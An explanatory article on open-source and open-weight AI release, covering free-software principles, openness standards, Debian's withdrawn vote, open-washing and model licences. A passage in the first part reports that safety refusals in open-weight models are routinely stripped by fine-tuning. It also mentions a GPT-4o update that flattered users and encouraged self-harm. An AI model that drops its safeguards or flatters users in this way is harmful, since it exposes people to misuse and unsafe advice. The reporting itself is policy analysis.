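# Open-source AI development and whether community norms can encourage responsible model release

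## What an open model is and what free-software values ask of it

An AI model is a system that has learned from many examples how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The companies behind the best-known models keep them on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish theirs for anyone to download, run and change. Many do so in the name of the free-software movement, which has held since the 1980s that people should control the programs they use. Once a model is public, its developer has little power over it. Much therefore depends on what developers choose to publish and when, and on whether others in the field can influence that choice without legal backing.

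### The parts of a model

To build a language model, a developer first chooses an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns input into output. A training program then runs a vast quantity of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the architecture to improve later predictions. These numbers are the weights, or parameters. After training, they determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them and a modest amount of code to run them has a complete working model.

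The developer also holds the training code (including the code that gathered and filtered the text), the training data and the documentation. The documentation is usually a model card, which describes how the developer trained the model, what it is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Models differ in how many of these parts the public can get.

| | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source |
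|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | On the developer's servers | Anyone can download them | Anyone can download them |
| Training code | Private | Usually private | Public |
| Training data | Private | Usually private | Public, or described in detail |
| Examples | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | OLMo, Pythia |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code carry no restriction on use. They also note that people often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, counts 68 models in 2026, of which 28 were closed, 40 had downloadable weights, and none was open source. Half of those 40 had licences that restrict use. OLMo and Pythia are open source, but RedMonk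 left them out because they did not compete with the models in its sample.

### The four freedoms

The standard people apply to such releases predates the models. Self (2025), in *Your digital life isn't yours*, traces it to a printer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab that kept jamming. Richard Stallman, a programmer there, wanted to change the printer's program to alert people on the network to jams. But the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, was secret, and a programmer at another university who had a copy had signed an agreement not to share it. In 1983 Stallman announced the GNU Project, a plan for an operating system made entirely of free software, and two years later he founded the Free Software Foundation.

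"Free" here refers to liberty and has nothing to do with price. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets out four freedoms that every user of a free program must have:

- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0);
- to study how it works and change it (freedom 1);
- to pass on copies (freedom 2);
- to pass on copies of their changed versions (freedom 3).

In 1998 another group gave much the same practice a different name. At a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February, shortly after Netscape announced the release of its browser's source code, they chose "open source" because they wanted a label that would make the business case without the political associations of "free software". Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative later that month. It adapted its definition from guidelines that the developers of Debian, a free operating system, had approved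 the year before (Open Source Initiative, 2006). The two camps differ far more in their reasons than in their software, and the GNU Project accepts that nearly all open-source programs are free software. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative extended the four freedoms to AI, as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system.

Stallman means "for any purpose" literally. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he argues that a licence clause against torture would fail, because a state that tortures would ignore the licence and its courts would dismiss the developer's suit. Clauses against private activities might be enforceable, which he thinks would be worse. Developers disagree about ethics, so an operating system built from many people's programs would accumulate incompatible bans, and users would have to check hundreds of licences before starting a task. He also objects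 on moral grounds, comparing the developer to the maker of a pen, who should have no say over what people write with it, even when they write an order to torture a dissident. The ordinary law still applies to users, so committing fraud with a free program is still illegal.

The only control Stallman leaves a program's author is the choice of which features to write. That control works less well for a model, because it learns chemistry and cooking from the same body of text, and a developer cannot leave out one particular ability without filtering the training data. Developers therefore usually train the finished model to refuse certain requests. The GNU Project's definition of free software covers a similar case. A program that arbitrarily rejects some inputs can still be free, because its users may publish a version without the "arbitrary nuisance code". On that reasoning, a developer may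 build refusals into a model but may not forbid anyone to remove them.

### Why a model fits these values badly

The freedoms to study and to modify both depend on source code, which the GNU Project defines as the preferred form of a program for making changes. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* uses the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, as an example: people wrote its source code, other people can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running version from it. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote. An engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model gives a particular answer, so researchers have to experiment on the model to find out.

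The "preferred form" of a model is therefore debatable. The Open Source Initiative defines it as the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Free Software Foundation, in slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference of free-software developers, said that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent of source code, and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch on free data. The most contested point is still how much of the data a developer must publish.

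Cost is another obstacle. A volunteer can correct a program on a laptop, but leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, so very few people could use a right to retrain one. Running a large model can also be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, although small versions of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. It concludes that one must ask both whether a developer has released something and who has the hardware and skill to use it.

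Releasing an open model is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the old one. A hosting platform can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

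Old copies of a faulty program survive too. The difference is partly in who wants the fix. A bug usually harms the person who runs the program, so that person has a reason to install the patch. Someone who values a model because it will help with a fraud has good reason to keep the version that does. Even well-meaning businesses may not bother to update. A fix to an open-weight model works only if the people who have built on the model choose to adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of practices that the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Free-software principles also leave that choice with users, since the GNU Project insists that a user's freedoms be permanent and irrevocable. That rule protects users against a developer who changes its mind, even for safety reasons.

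Fine-tuning makes published weights useful to people who could not have trained the model themselves. A user continues the training on a small set of new examples, such as legal documents or text in a language the developer neglected, which adjusts the weights to suit the new material. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training.

Developers train refusals through the same process, pairing harmful requests with refusals until declining becomes the likely response. Further training on examples in which the model complies can shift the weights back, and the knowledge needed to comply is often still there. Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable, but according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), others have reversed such protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues conclude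 that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. Whoever runs the model can also switch off external filters that check its inputs and outputs, so these filters are no substitute.

Removing safeguards from open-weight models is now common practice. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless and widely used. The largest models are harder to tamper with, and Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to succeed. But once one group publishes its altered copy, others can use it without repeating the work, and the original developer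 cannot see who they are.

### What a release norm is

Developers largely lose control of a model once they release it, so the decision to release matters a great deal. A release norm is a shared expectation about how developers should publish models, which people uphold through reputation, imitation or exclusion rather than through courts. For example, the expectation that developers will test a model for dangerous knowledge before publishing its weights is acting as a norm if researchers criticise a laboratory for skipping the test, or if a rival adopts the test because serious laboratories do it.

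A licence grants legal permission on conditions that bind the people who download the model, but it doesn't limit what the developer who wrote it can publish. A platform rule is a site's condition for hosting a model, and the site enforces it by taking the model down. A law applies to every developer within its reach, including those who disagree with it, and the state can punish a breach. These categories are not fully separate. Developers may come to expect a certain licence of each other, and Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements.

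AI research had a strong norm in favour of publication before many people worried about dangerous weights. As evidence, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point to researchers' backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to charge for access, and to conferences that demanded code and data from authors. Norms of caution came later and were weaker at the start. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) said that norms for responsible development and deployment were not yet well established, and looked to universities and other non-profit institutions to set them by example. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a review board to develop norms for giving outside researchers access to models. Whittlestone and Ovadya had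 already noted that biology and computer security do not rely on informal norms alone. Specialist bodies in biology classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security has centres that manage the disclosure of dangerous flaws.

The people who might uphold a norm in AI have little in common. Volunteer communities built some early open models, including BLOOM, from the international BigScience project. Non-profit laboratories publish the most complete ones, including Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. The most capable open-weight models come from companies, including Meta and OpenAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. The best of these models trail the leading closed models by less than a year. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai decide which models stay on their sites. Governments can legislate, but they also try voluntary measures.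 In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers adopted a non-binding vocabulary for AI openness and credited developers, researchers and other practitioners with shaping the norms of open source over time. A volunteer whose standing depends on peers' good opinion is easier for a community of practitioners to influence than a company with its own commercial reasons to publish.

### Two meanings of responsible release

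These actors also disagree about what a norm should require, because "responsible release" can mean two things. It can mean openness, where a developer publishes enough for others to check its claims and rebuild its work. For example, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains that researchers could add new information to OLMo's training data and observe how the model memorised or forgot it, because Ai2 had published the full data and intermediate versions of the model. Responsible release can also mean restraint, where a developer withholds or delays what could do serious harm.

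Whittlestone and Ovadya note that the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, includes a principle that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all" and another that recommends restricting access when misuse is likely to endanger public health or safety. These principles conflicted in February 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a bid for publicity.

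Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most people in this dispute share more values than they think and differ over facts. They may disagree about whether misuse is more dangerous than the concentration of power in a few wealthy laboratories, or whether withholding a model achieves anything when another group could soon publish an equivalent one. They may also disagree about how soon much more harmful systems will arrive, and so about whether to build norms before anyone needs them. Casper and colleagues report that developers of closed models now describe their own systems as approaching critical risk thresholds, so the question of timing is less speculative than it was in 2019.

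Openness and restraint can coexist. A developer can publish its test results and an account of its data while keeping the weights private, and there is little reason to hold back a model too weak to do serious harm. The conflict is sharpest for capable models, because the files that let an independent researcher examine a model also let a criminal strip out its refusals. The four freedoms don't let a developer serve only the researcher, since freedom 0 rules out any test of the user's purpose. The Open Source Initiative calls responsible development "a separate conversation" from its definition. A developer in doubt has some reason to wait, because it can publish a withheld model later but can never recall a published one. Until it publishes the weights, however, outsiders can examine the model only as far as the developer lets them.

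## Deciding which parts of a model to publish

A developer can publish a model's weights, code and training data, as well as copies of the weights saved during training. Most developers of open models publish the weights and little else. Groups with roots in free software have written standards for how much more a developer should publish before calling a model open or free.

### What each part lets an outsider do

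With the weights alone, people can run a model on their own machines or choose a company to host it. They can fine-tune it without showing the developer their data, and measure what happens inside it as it works. They can also adapt it to smaller hardware. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1,508 GB at full size. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the software company Unsloth soon offered compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely. The smallest took up 217 GB but was clearly lower in quality. A 467 GB copy would just fit on an Apple desktop that costs a little over €10,000.

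Weights alone do not show how the developer produced them, so outsiders also need the code that filtered the data, ran the training and scored the result. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 shows why the scoring code matters. It gives results for ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, on which GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks in "2h" and Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model, completed 36. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT firm noze, points out that Z.ai rescaled the time by the speed at which each model writes, so the models had equal amounts of text to work with but unequal amounts of actual time. noze considers this defensible, but readers know about it only because Z.ai explained it in a footnote. With the evaluation code, they could also rerun the test.

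Training data helps people find the cause of a model's behaviour. If a model repeats a false claim or somebody's home address, a researcher who has the data can search it for the text the model learned from. With only the weights, the researcher can show that the model does this but has to guess why. People with the data can also remove the offending text and retrain the model, if they can afford to.

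Copies of the weights saved during training are called intermediate checkpoints. By comparing them, researchers can see when a model learned a fact or a skill and, if they also have the training data in its original order, what the model had just been trained on. The study of how Olmo memorised and forgot new information depended on both. Researchers can also test a different choice of data late in training by starting from a checkpoint, which takes less compute than starting from an untrained model.

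### What the standards require

The Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, requires developers to release the weights, the complete code and "data information". To meet the last requirement, developers must describe all the training data, including any they cannot share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list every dataset that is public or available from a third party, even for a fee, and say where to get it. The definition mentions checkpoints only as an example of what developers might include with the weights.

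The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers must share any data that others may legally copy, modify and pass on, while the definition requires them only to list that data.

The Free Software Foundation wants more, but has not finished its criteria. FOSS Force, a news site, quotes its central rule that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data, and the scripts that process it, respect the four freedoms. In their slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz called the criteria a work in progress with no deadline.

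The foundation has since become more specific about what it wants. In March 2026 it complained that Anthropic had apparently trained models on a book whose copyright the foundation holds. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, it said the right remedy was to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. It gave much the same list in April, when it rejected licences that ban harmful uses. Meanwhile, the Free Software Directory, which the foundation hosts, assesses only the software in machine learning applications, not the data or the model, according to its *Machine Learning Team* page.

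White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, proposed grades in place of a single test. White and Haddad wrote it at the Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects. Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, describes the framework as it stood in May 2026, with 17 components and three classes:

| Class | What the developer publishes | What users can do with it |
|---|---|---|
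| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a report or paper, evaluation results, a model card and a data card | Use it for anything, fine-tune it, build products |
| II, Open Tooling Model | All of Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluation, and the evaluation data | Understand the training, check benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science Model | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it and intermediate checkpoints | Audit the whole process, build a similar model |

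Every component must have a licence that grants the four freedoms, so a developer that publishes many components under a restrictive licence does not qualify for any class.

The Open Source AI Definition falls between Classes I and II. It requires the code that prepared the data, as Class I does, but not the data itself. A Class III "Open Model" can fall well short of the definition, since its developer may keep the training code private and describe the data only in outline.

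### Whether a description of the data is enough

Some data should stay private. A hospital that trains a model to recognise disease cannot publish its patients' records, but it can describe them in enough detail for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The Open Source Initiative wants such a model to be able to qualify as open source. It makes a similar case for models trained on Indigenous knowledge that communities protect under their own rules.

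Copyright affects far more models. All Things Open, an open-source publisher, notes that EU law lets developers train on copyrighted works in some circumstances but doesn't let them redistribute those works. A rule requiring developers to publish their training data would force them to break the law or use much less text. Even public-domain data has an uncertain legal status, because countries define the public domain differently. A developer that can legally use a text at home can't promise that someone abroad can too. The Open Source Initiative concludes that a strict publication rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

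The Open Source Initiative also worries about punishing honest developers. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* points to The Pile and Dolma, two public datasets that contain legally questionable material. The organisation suspects that companies with closed models used the same material for training, but proving this would be difficult and expensive. A developer that publishes its data provides that proof itself. This discourages developers from publishing their data, but it also discourages them from publishing a detailed list of sources, so the definition reduces the problem without removing it.

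The case for requiring developers to publish training data starts from the principle of equal access. In *Back to basics*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, pabs (2025) argues that free software aims to give later recipients nearly the same access to a work as its author has. A description of the data does not give them that access. A contributor to *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, observes that for many models most of the work goes into collecting and curating the dataset. Outsiders who receive only a description must repeat that work and cannot improve the original.

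Outsiders also have trouble checking a description of training data. If a developer leaves out an embarrassing source, nobody without the data is likely to notice. Under the definition, a skilled person must be able to build a "substantially equivalent" system from what is released, but hardly anyone can afford to check. Public data also disappears when websites close or links break, and the Open Source Initiative accepts that communities still have to work out how to preserve it.

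Good documentation can be useful even when a developer withholds the training data. DeepSeek withheld the data for R1 when it released the model in January 2025, but Hugging Face started work on its own version of R1 within days. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) attributes this to the quality of DeepSeek's documentation.

The two organisations are closer on medical data than they seem, and they mostly disagree about what to call the hospital's model. FOSS Force (2025) reports that the Free Software Foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold such data. It would still call the application nonfree, but it might excuse its use in a job vital to society if the software is free and users can retrain the model, either from its current state or from scratch. A commenter taking the Open Source Initiative's side in the forum thread stressed that both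 organisations deny that training data is source code in the usual sense.

The foundation's answer seems better here, because it allows the hospital's model without calling something "free" that users cannot fully study. It helps much less with copyright. Nearly all capable language models are trained on web pages whose authors never granted the four freedoms, and few of these models do a specialised job that is vital to society. If the foundation keeps its rule, almost none of them can be free, however much their developers publish.

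### How Debian's vote ended

Debian's volunteers had to consider this question because they decide which packages go into an operating system. The "main" section of Debian's archive holds only software that meets the project's free-software guidelines. On 21 April 2025, Debian opened discussion on a proposal by Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, sponsored by eight other developers. The proposal, reproduced in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), would have kept a model out of main if it had a free licence but came without its original training data or training program. It did not specify whether such a model could go into the separate "non-free" section. According to Debian's supporting material, some models excluded by this rule might still satisfy the Open Source AI Definition.

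The strongest objection came from another developer, Sam Hartman. In *Re: Draft: Proposal Alternative*, Hartman (2025) expected a junk mail filter trained only on freely licensed mail to work significantly worse. Many mail programs include a filter that learns to recognize junk mail by training on private messages and spam, and spammers have no reason to license their messages freely. Hartman wrote that people had often been asked to give up convenient products for free software, but never a whole type of program. When a colleague doubted that a filter trained on private mail and spam could be free software at all, he responded, "If that's true, then software freedom is wrong." Under his own proposal, the test would have been whether people could modify the model in practice.

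Storage was also a problem, because a language model's training data could overwhelm the mirrors, which are full copies of Debian's archive run by volunteers. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a reader's comment on LWN, collects questions that the proposal left open. Stefano Zacchiroli, a Debian developer, had asked whether the project should package the datasets, build a separate store for them or link to sites outside its control. Ian Jackson thought the wording obviously required the data and training code to be in main, and therefore to be free as well. geofft added that many training programs need CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, and asked whether a model would qualify if it could run without CUDA but not be retrained without it.

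Debian never voted on any of this. Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025. In a message quoted in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he wrote that the community was "underprepared", that people with other views had had too little time to prepare, and that the lack of other options could make the result less convincing. Hartman's alternative had too few sponsors to reach the ballot, but he withdrew it the same day to make an accidental vote less likely (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025). Debian's constitution cancels a resolution once nobody maintains any of its options, and Debian now lists this one as withdrawn.

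Zhou thought he might need a couple of months to prepare a better version. Debian's vote on AI in August 2026 was instead about whether contributors may use AI tools in their work. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*, developers chose an option that allows the tools and holds contributors responsible for the results. The option's text, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), leaves the existing licensing policies in force and does not settle which models can enter main. Debian developers have a machine-learning policy from an earlier argument, but it is unofficial.

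The other standards had not changed much by late 2026 either. In September, the Open Source Initiative's website still listed version 1.0 of its definition. The Initiative had presented a broader "vision" of AI openness to the G7 ministers in May, and the ministers agreed that the meaning of open-source AI was still in dispute.

### Three models against the standards

GLM-5.3 is a useful test because Z.ai has published more than the weights. Its model card explains the evaluations at length, and SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai built its training system on two open-source tools, slime and SAO. Those tools are general, so an outsider would still need the code and settings for GLM-5.3 itself. The model card does not describe the training data, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists as undisclosed.

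The licence is another obstacle. It follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, except that some companies must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. The condition applies to companies that sell access to models and, with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion in any twelve months. noze concludes that this condition puts the model outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, although very few companies will ever be affected. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence, which solves the licence problem, but its data is still unpublished.

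Olmo, from Ai2, and Apertus, from public research institutes in Switzerland, are much more open. When the Open Source Initiative's volunteers tested the definition in 2024, an early version of Olmo passed. The organisation does not certify individual models, so the entries for Apertus and newer versions of Olmo are estimates. They rely mainly on the European Open Source AI Index, which researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintain. OpenUK reports that Apertus and Olmo 3 were both in the index's top four in July 2026.

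| Standard | GLM-5.3 | Olmo | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Fails on data, code and licence | An early version passed; newer ones probably would | Probably passes |
| Free Software Foundation's draft criteria | Fails | Doubtful: the data is public, but not all of it is free | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Debian's 2025 proposal | Kept out of main | Allowed, unless the data must be in main too | Probably the same as Olmo |
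| Model Openness Framework | No class, because of the licence | Class I if all the data counts as openly licensed, otherwise probably Class II | Probably the same as Olmo |

Neither of the fully open models easily meets the standards that require free data. Anyone can download and search Olmo's training text, as researchers need to, but Ai2 cannot grant rights over web pages that other people wrote. A developer can therefore do nearly everything that supporters of openness ask and still not meet the Free Software Foundation's rule.

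### Open-washing and the openness indexes

"Open-washing" means describing a release as open when it does not meet the standards for openness. Meta is the best-known case. Mark Zuckerberg announced Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, although its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission and barred people from using its output to improve other language models. The Open Source Initiative has no trademark on "open source" and could not sue, so it and its allies could only criticise Meta publicly. By 2024, *The New York Times* and *The Economist* were reporting the complaints.

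Researchers have built indexes to make that criticism more precise. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) trace theirs, the European Open Source AI Index, to a table of chatbots described as open, which they launched in July 2023. In 2024 they found that most models whose developers called them open were open-weight at best. The index rates 14 components of each model as open, partly open or closed. OpenUK reports that the index covered 123 models on 3 July 2026. YuLan-Mini, BLOOM, OLMo 3 and Apertus were at the top, with Llama, Mistral and Qwen well below.

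The European Open Source AI Index also publishes criticism of particular companies. In August 2025 it said that Proton, a company known for private email, had set a "new record in open-washing" with its assistant, Lumo. In December it described the Mistral 3 models as useful to Europe but not a new standard for openness.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much leading companies disclose, whether or not they publish weights. OpenUK gives average scores of 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Part of the fall may come from a change of method, since companies reported on themselves in 2024 and the later round had more supervision. But the share of companies willing to report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year. A developer can publish a model's weights and still disclose very little about how it made the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba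 both publish weights that millions of people use, but they scored 32 and 26 in the last round, while IBM scored 95.

Little evidence suggests that the open-source label has persuaded developers to publish more. The five models that passed the Open Source Initiative's tests (Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5) were already public when volunteers used them to test its draft definition, so the definition can't have been the reason their developers published so much. OpenUK counts only 25 organisations and about 170 individuals among the definition's endorsers, and notes that developers are largely absent. RedMonk found no open-source models in its 2026 survey of competitive models.

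The criticism has had more effect on what people call these models. OpenUK describes a move since early 2025 from "open-source AI" towards "open-weight models" and "AI openness". "AI openness" is vague enough to cover almost anything. "Open-weight" is an improvement, because buyers and regulators can see from the term what they are getting. But it also gives companies an accurate name for a release without data or training code, so they have less reason to publish either.

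Developers have changed how they license models more than whether they publish training data. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, note that DeepSeek used a custom licence for V3 but chose MIT for R1, and that many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0, both permissive licences, in 2025. They attribute this to DeepSeek's example, so imitation of a successful rival appears to have spread permissive licensing where a formal definition had not. A permissive licence is also easy to adopt, whereas publishing training data would expose a company to copyright claims and show competitors how it built the model. The developers that do publish their data are mostly non-profit laboratories and public institutions, which have less to lose.

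## Choosing a licence

A developer that has decided which files to publish must also decide what other people may do with them. A licence works through copyright, which forbids copying or adapting a protected work without the owner's permission. Permissive licences require little more than credit. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to share it on the same terms. Some companies write their own licences to protect their business. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid harmful uses.

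### Permissive and copyleft licences

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and sell a model, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copy they pass on. A company can fine-tune a model released under either licence and keep the result secret. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) counted the licences of 605,367 models on Hugging Face in April 2025 and found that 62.8% were permissive and only 0.6% were copyleft.

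The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which Stallman wrote for the GNU Project. A company may change a GPL program and use it privately, but if it gives the changed program to customers, it must also give them the source code and the right to share it. That condition is hard to apply to a model, because people disagree about what a model's source code is.

Some authors have instead tried to set terms for models through the licences on training data. The book behind the Free Software Foundation's complaint against Anthropic was *Free as in Freedom*, an account of Stallman's campaign. Suber (2026) reports in *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* that the book's licence lets anyone use it but requires derivative works to stay free. The developer of Remind, a calendar program, forbids anyone to train a model on its code unless they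 release everything the model produces under version 2 of the GPL. In *Is it free software?*, a comment on LWN, rfontana (2026) suspects that this notice turns the GPL into a different licence, which may no longer count as free.

Both efforts need courts to treat a model, or its output, as an adaptation of the training text. As Jewitt and colleagues note, a US court found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that AI training was an "exceedingly transformative" fair use. Fair use requires no permission, so a licence's conditions do not apply to it. Other courts may disagree, but for now copyleft gives authors little control over models trained on their work.

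### Company licences

Meta's Llama 4 Community License looks permissive to most users because they can change the model and sell products built on it. But it keeps Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users, and *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) also lists naming rules. Products or their documentation must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who distributes a model made with Llama or its output must start the model's name with "Llama". The Llama licences also include an acceptable use policy, as *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) notes, so they combine commercial terms with use restrictions.

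Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used to ask large users of its models for credit and now asks some of them for money. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence, with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Under its licence for Kimi K3, a year later, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

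The $20 million threshold includes revenue unrelated to Kimi. Huxiu's *开源模型商业化转向* (2026) describes a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models and owes Moonshot nothing. A cloud company with revenue of $10 billion may need an agreement as soon as it offers K3. Moonshot has held talks with companies including Microsoft and DigitalOcean about taking up to 30% of the revenue from offering K3.

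Mistral was stricter with Devstral 2, a coding model it released in December 2025. The model's "modified MIT" licence gives no rights to a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, even over derivatives that others made, as Willison points out.

Commercial conditions like these are fairly easy to police because cloud companies advertise the models they sell and have lawyers and known addresses, and the developer gains financially by pursuing them. A ban on harassment is harder to police because the developer has none of these advantages.

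### Responsible AI Licenses

Researchers proposed licences that restrict how AI may be used in 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that such licences would make responsible use legally enforceable and help create norms, as a complement to legislation. The idea became prominent in 2022, when BigScience published BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). BigScience and the RAIL organisation then wrote a general version, Open RAIL-M, that other developers could apply to their own models. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, compares this move to a general licence with the history of the GPL, which grew out of licences for individual GNU programs.

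An OpenRAIL is a RAIL that lets people use, change, share and sell the model freely as long as they respect the listed restrictions and pass them on. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, compared 77 clauses from seven licences, including BLOOM's and Llama 2's, and sorted them into 22 types. These are some of the uses that the clauses forbid:

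| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | Treating people differently because of a legally protected characteristic; predicting that someone will commit a crime |
| Disinformation | Spreading verifiably false information to harm people; imitating someone's face or voice without consent |
| Law | Breaking any applicable law; making legally binding decisions with no human involved |
| Privacy | Spreading personal information that could be used to harm someone |
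| Health | Giving medical advice without accreditation or professional oversight |
| Military and surveillance | Deploying weapons; identifying people in public in real time for the police |
| Other | Producing malware |

Almost all of the seven licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Other clauses were less common, and most were prohibitions without exceptions.

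Each licence also requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the original restrictions. Someone who fine-tunes BLOOM for legal work, for example, must forbid their users to predict crime with it. This mechanism comes from copyleft, but here it passes on prohibitions, and an OpenRAIL lets developers keep their changes to the model secret.

RAIL licences cause trouble when people combine components. A project that draws on two RAIL models will usually have to follow the stricter set of rules. If it also includes GPL code, the GPL's requirements may prevent its developer from using an OpenRAIL at all. McDuff and colleagues therefore want standard clauses, a tool that assembles licences from them, and another that scans a project's components for conflicts.

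### The Free Software Foundation's objection

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation's licensing and compliance manager published a post, "RAIL: Nonfree and unethical". The foundation defines any licence that denies users their freedom as nonfree and unethical, so it can condemn RAIL for the ban on harmful uses alone. But the post also makes practical arguments, and Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes it at length.

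The foundation objects that RAIL does not require developers to release what users need to control their own computing, such as the training data or the source code. A company can withhold these and still advertise its model as responsible. The foundation also argues that the restrictions do not stop the company from using the licence to exercise power over its users, and that they may prevent someone from using a program for the common good. It would prefer public support for free tools, strong copyleft licences, and organisations that hold copyrights and have the money to enforce them.

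McDuff, who also worked on the original proposal for behavioural licences, had made the case for them with colleagues two years earlier. They argued that without such licences, many developers would have to choose between publishing with no restrictions and not publishing at all. Legislation is slow, and a developer may know about dangers that a general law would miss. For example, a translation model that makes many mistakes may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical documents. The four developers they interviewed had released well-known projects under behavioural licences, and said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used.

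Some free-software developers feel the same conflict. Matthew Garrett, who blogs as mjg59 (2019), wrote that copyleft doesn't stop people from using shared code to take away other freedoms, for example through mass surveillance. He also saw that a remedy can turn out badly. The licence for JSON, a data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil" without defining either word.

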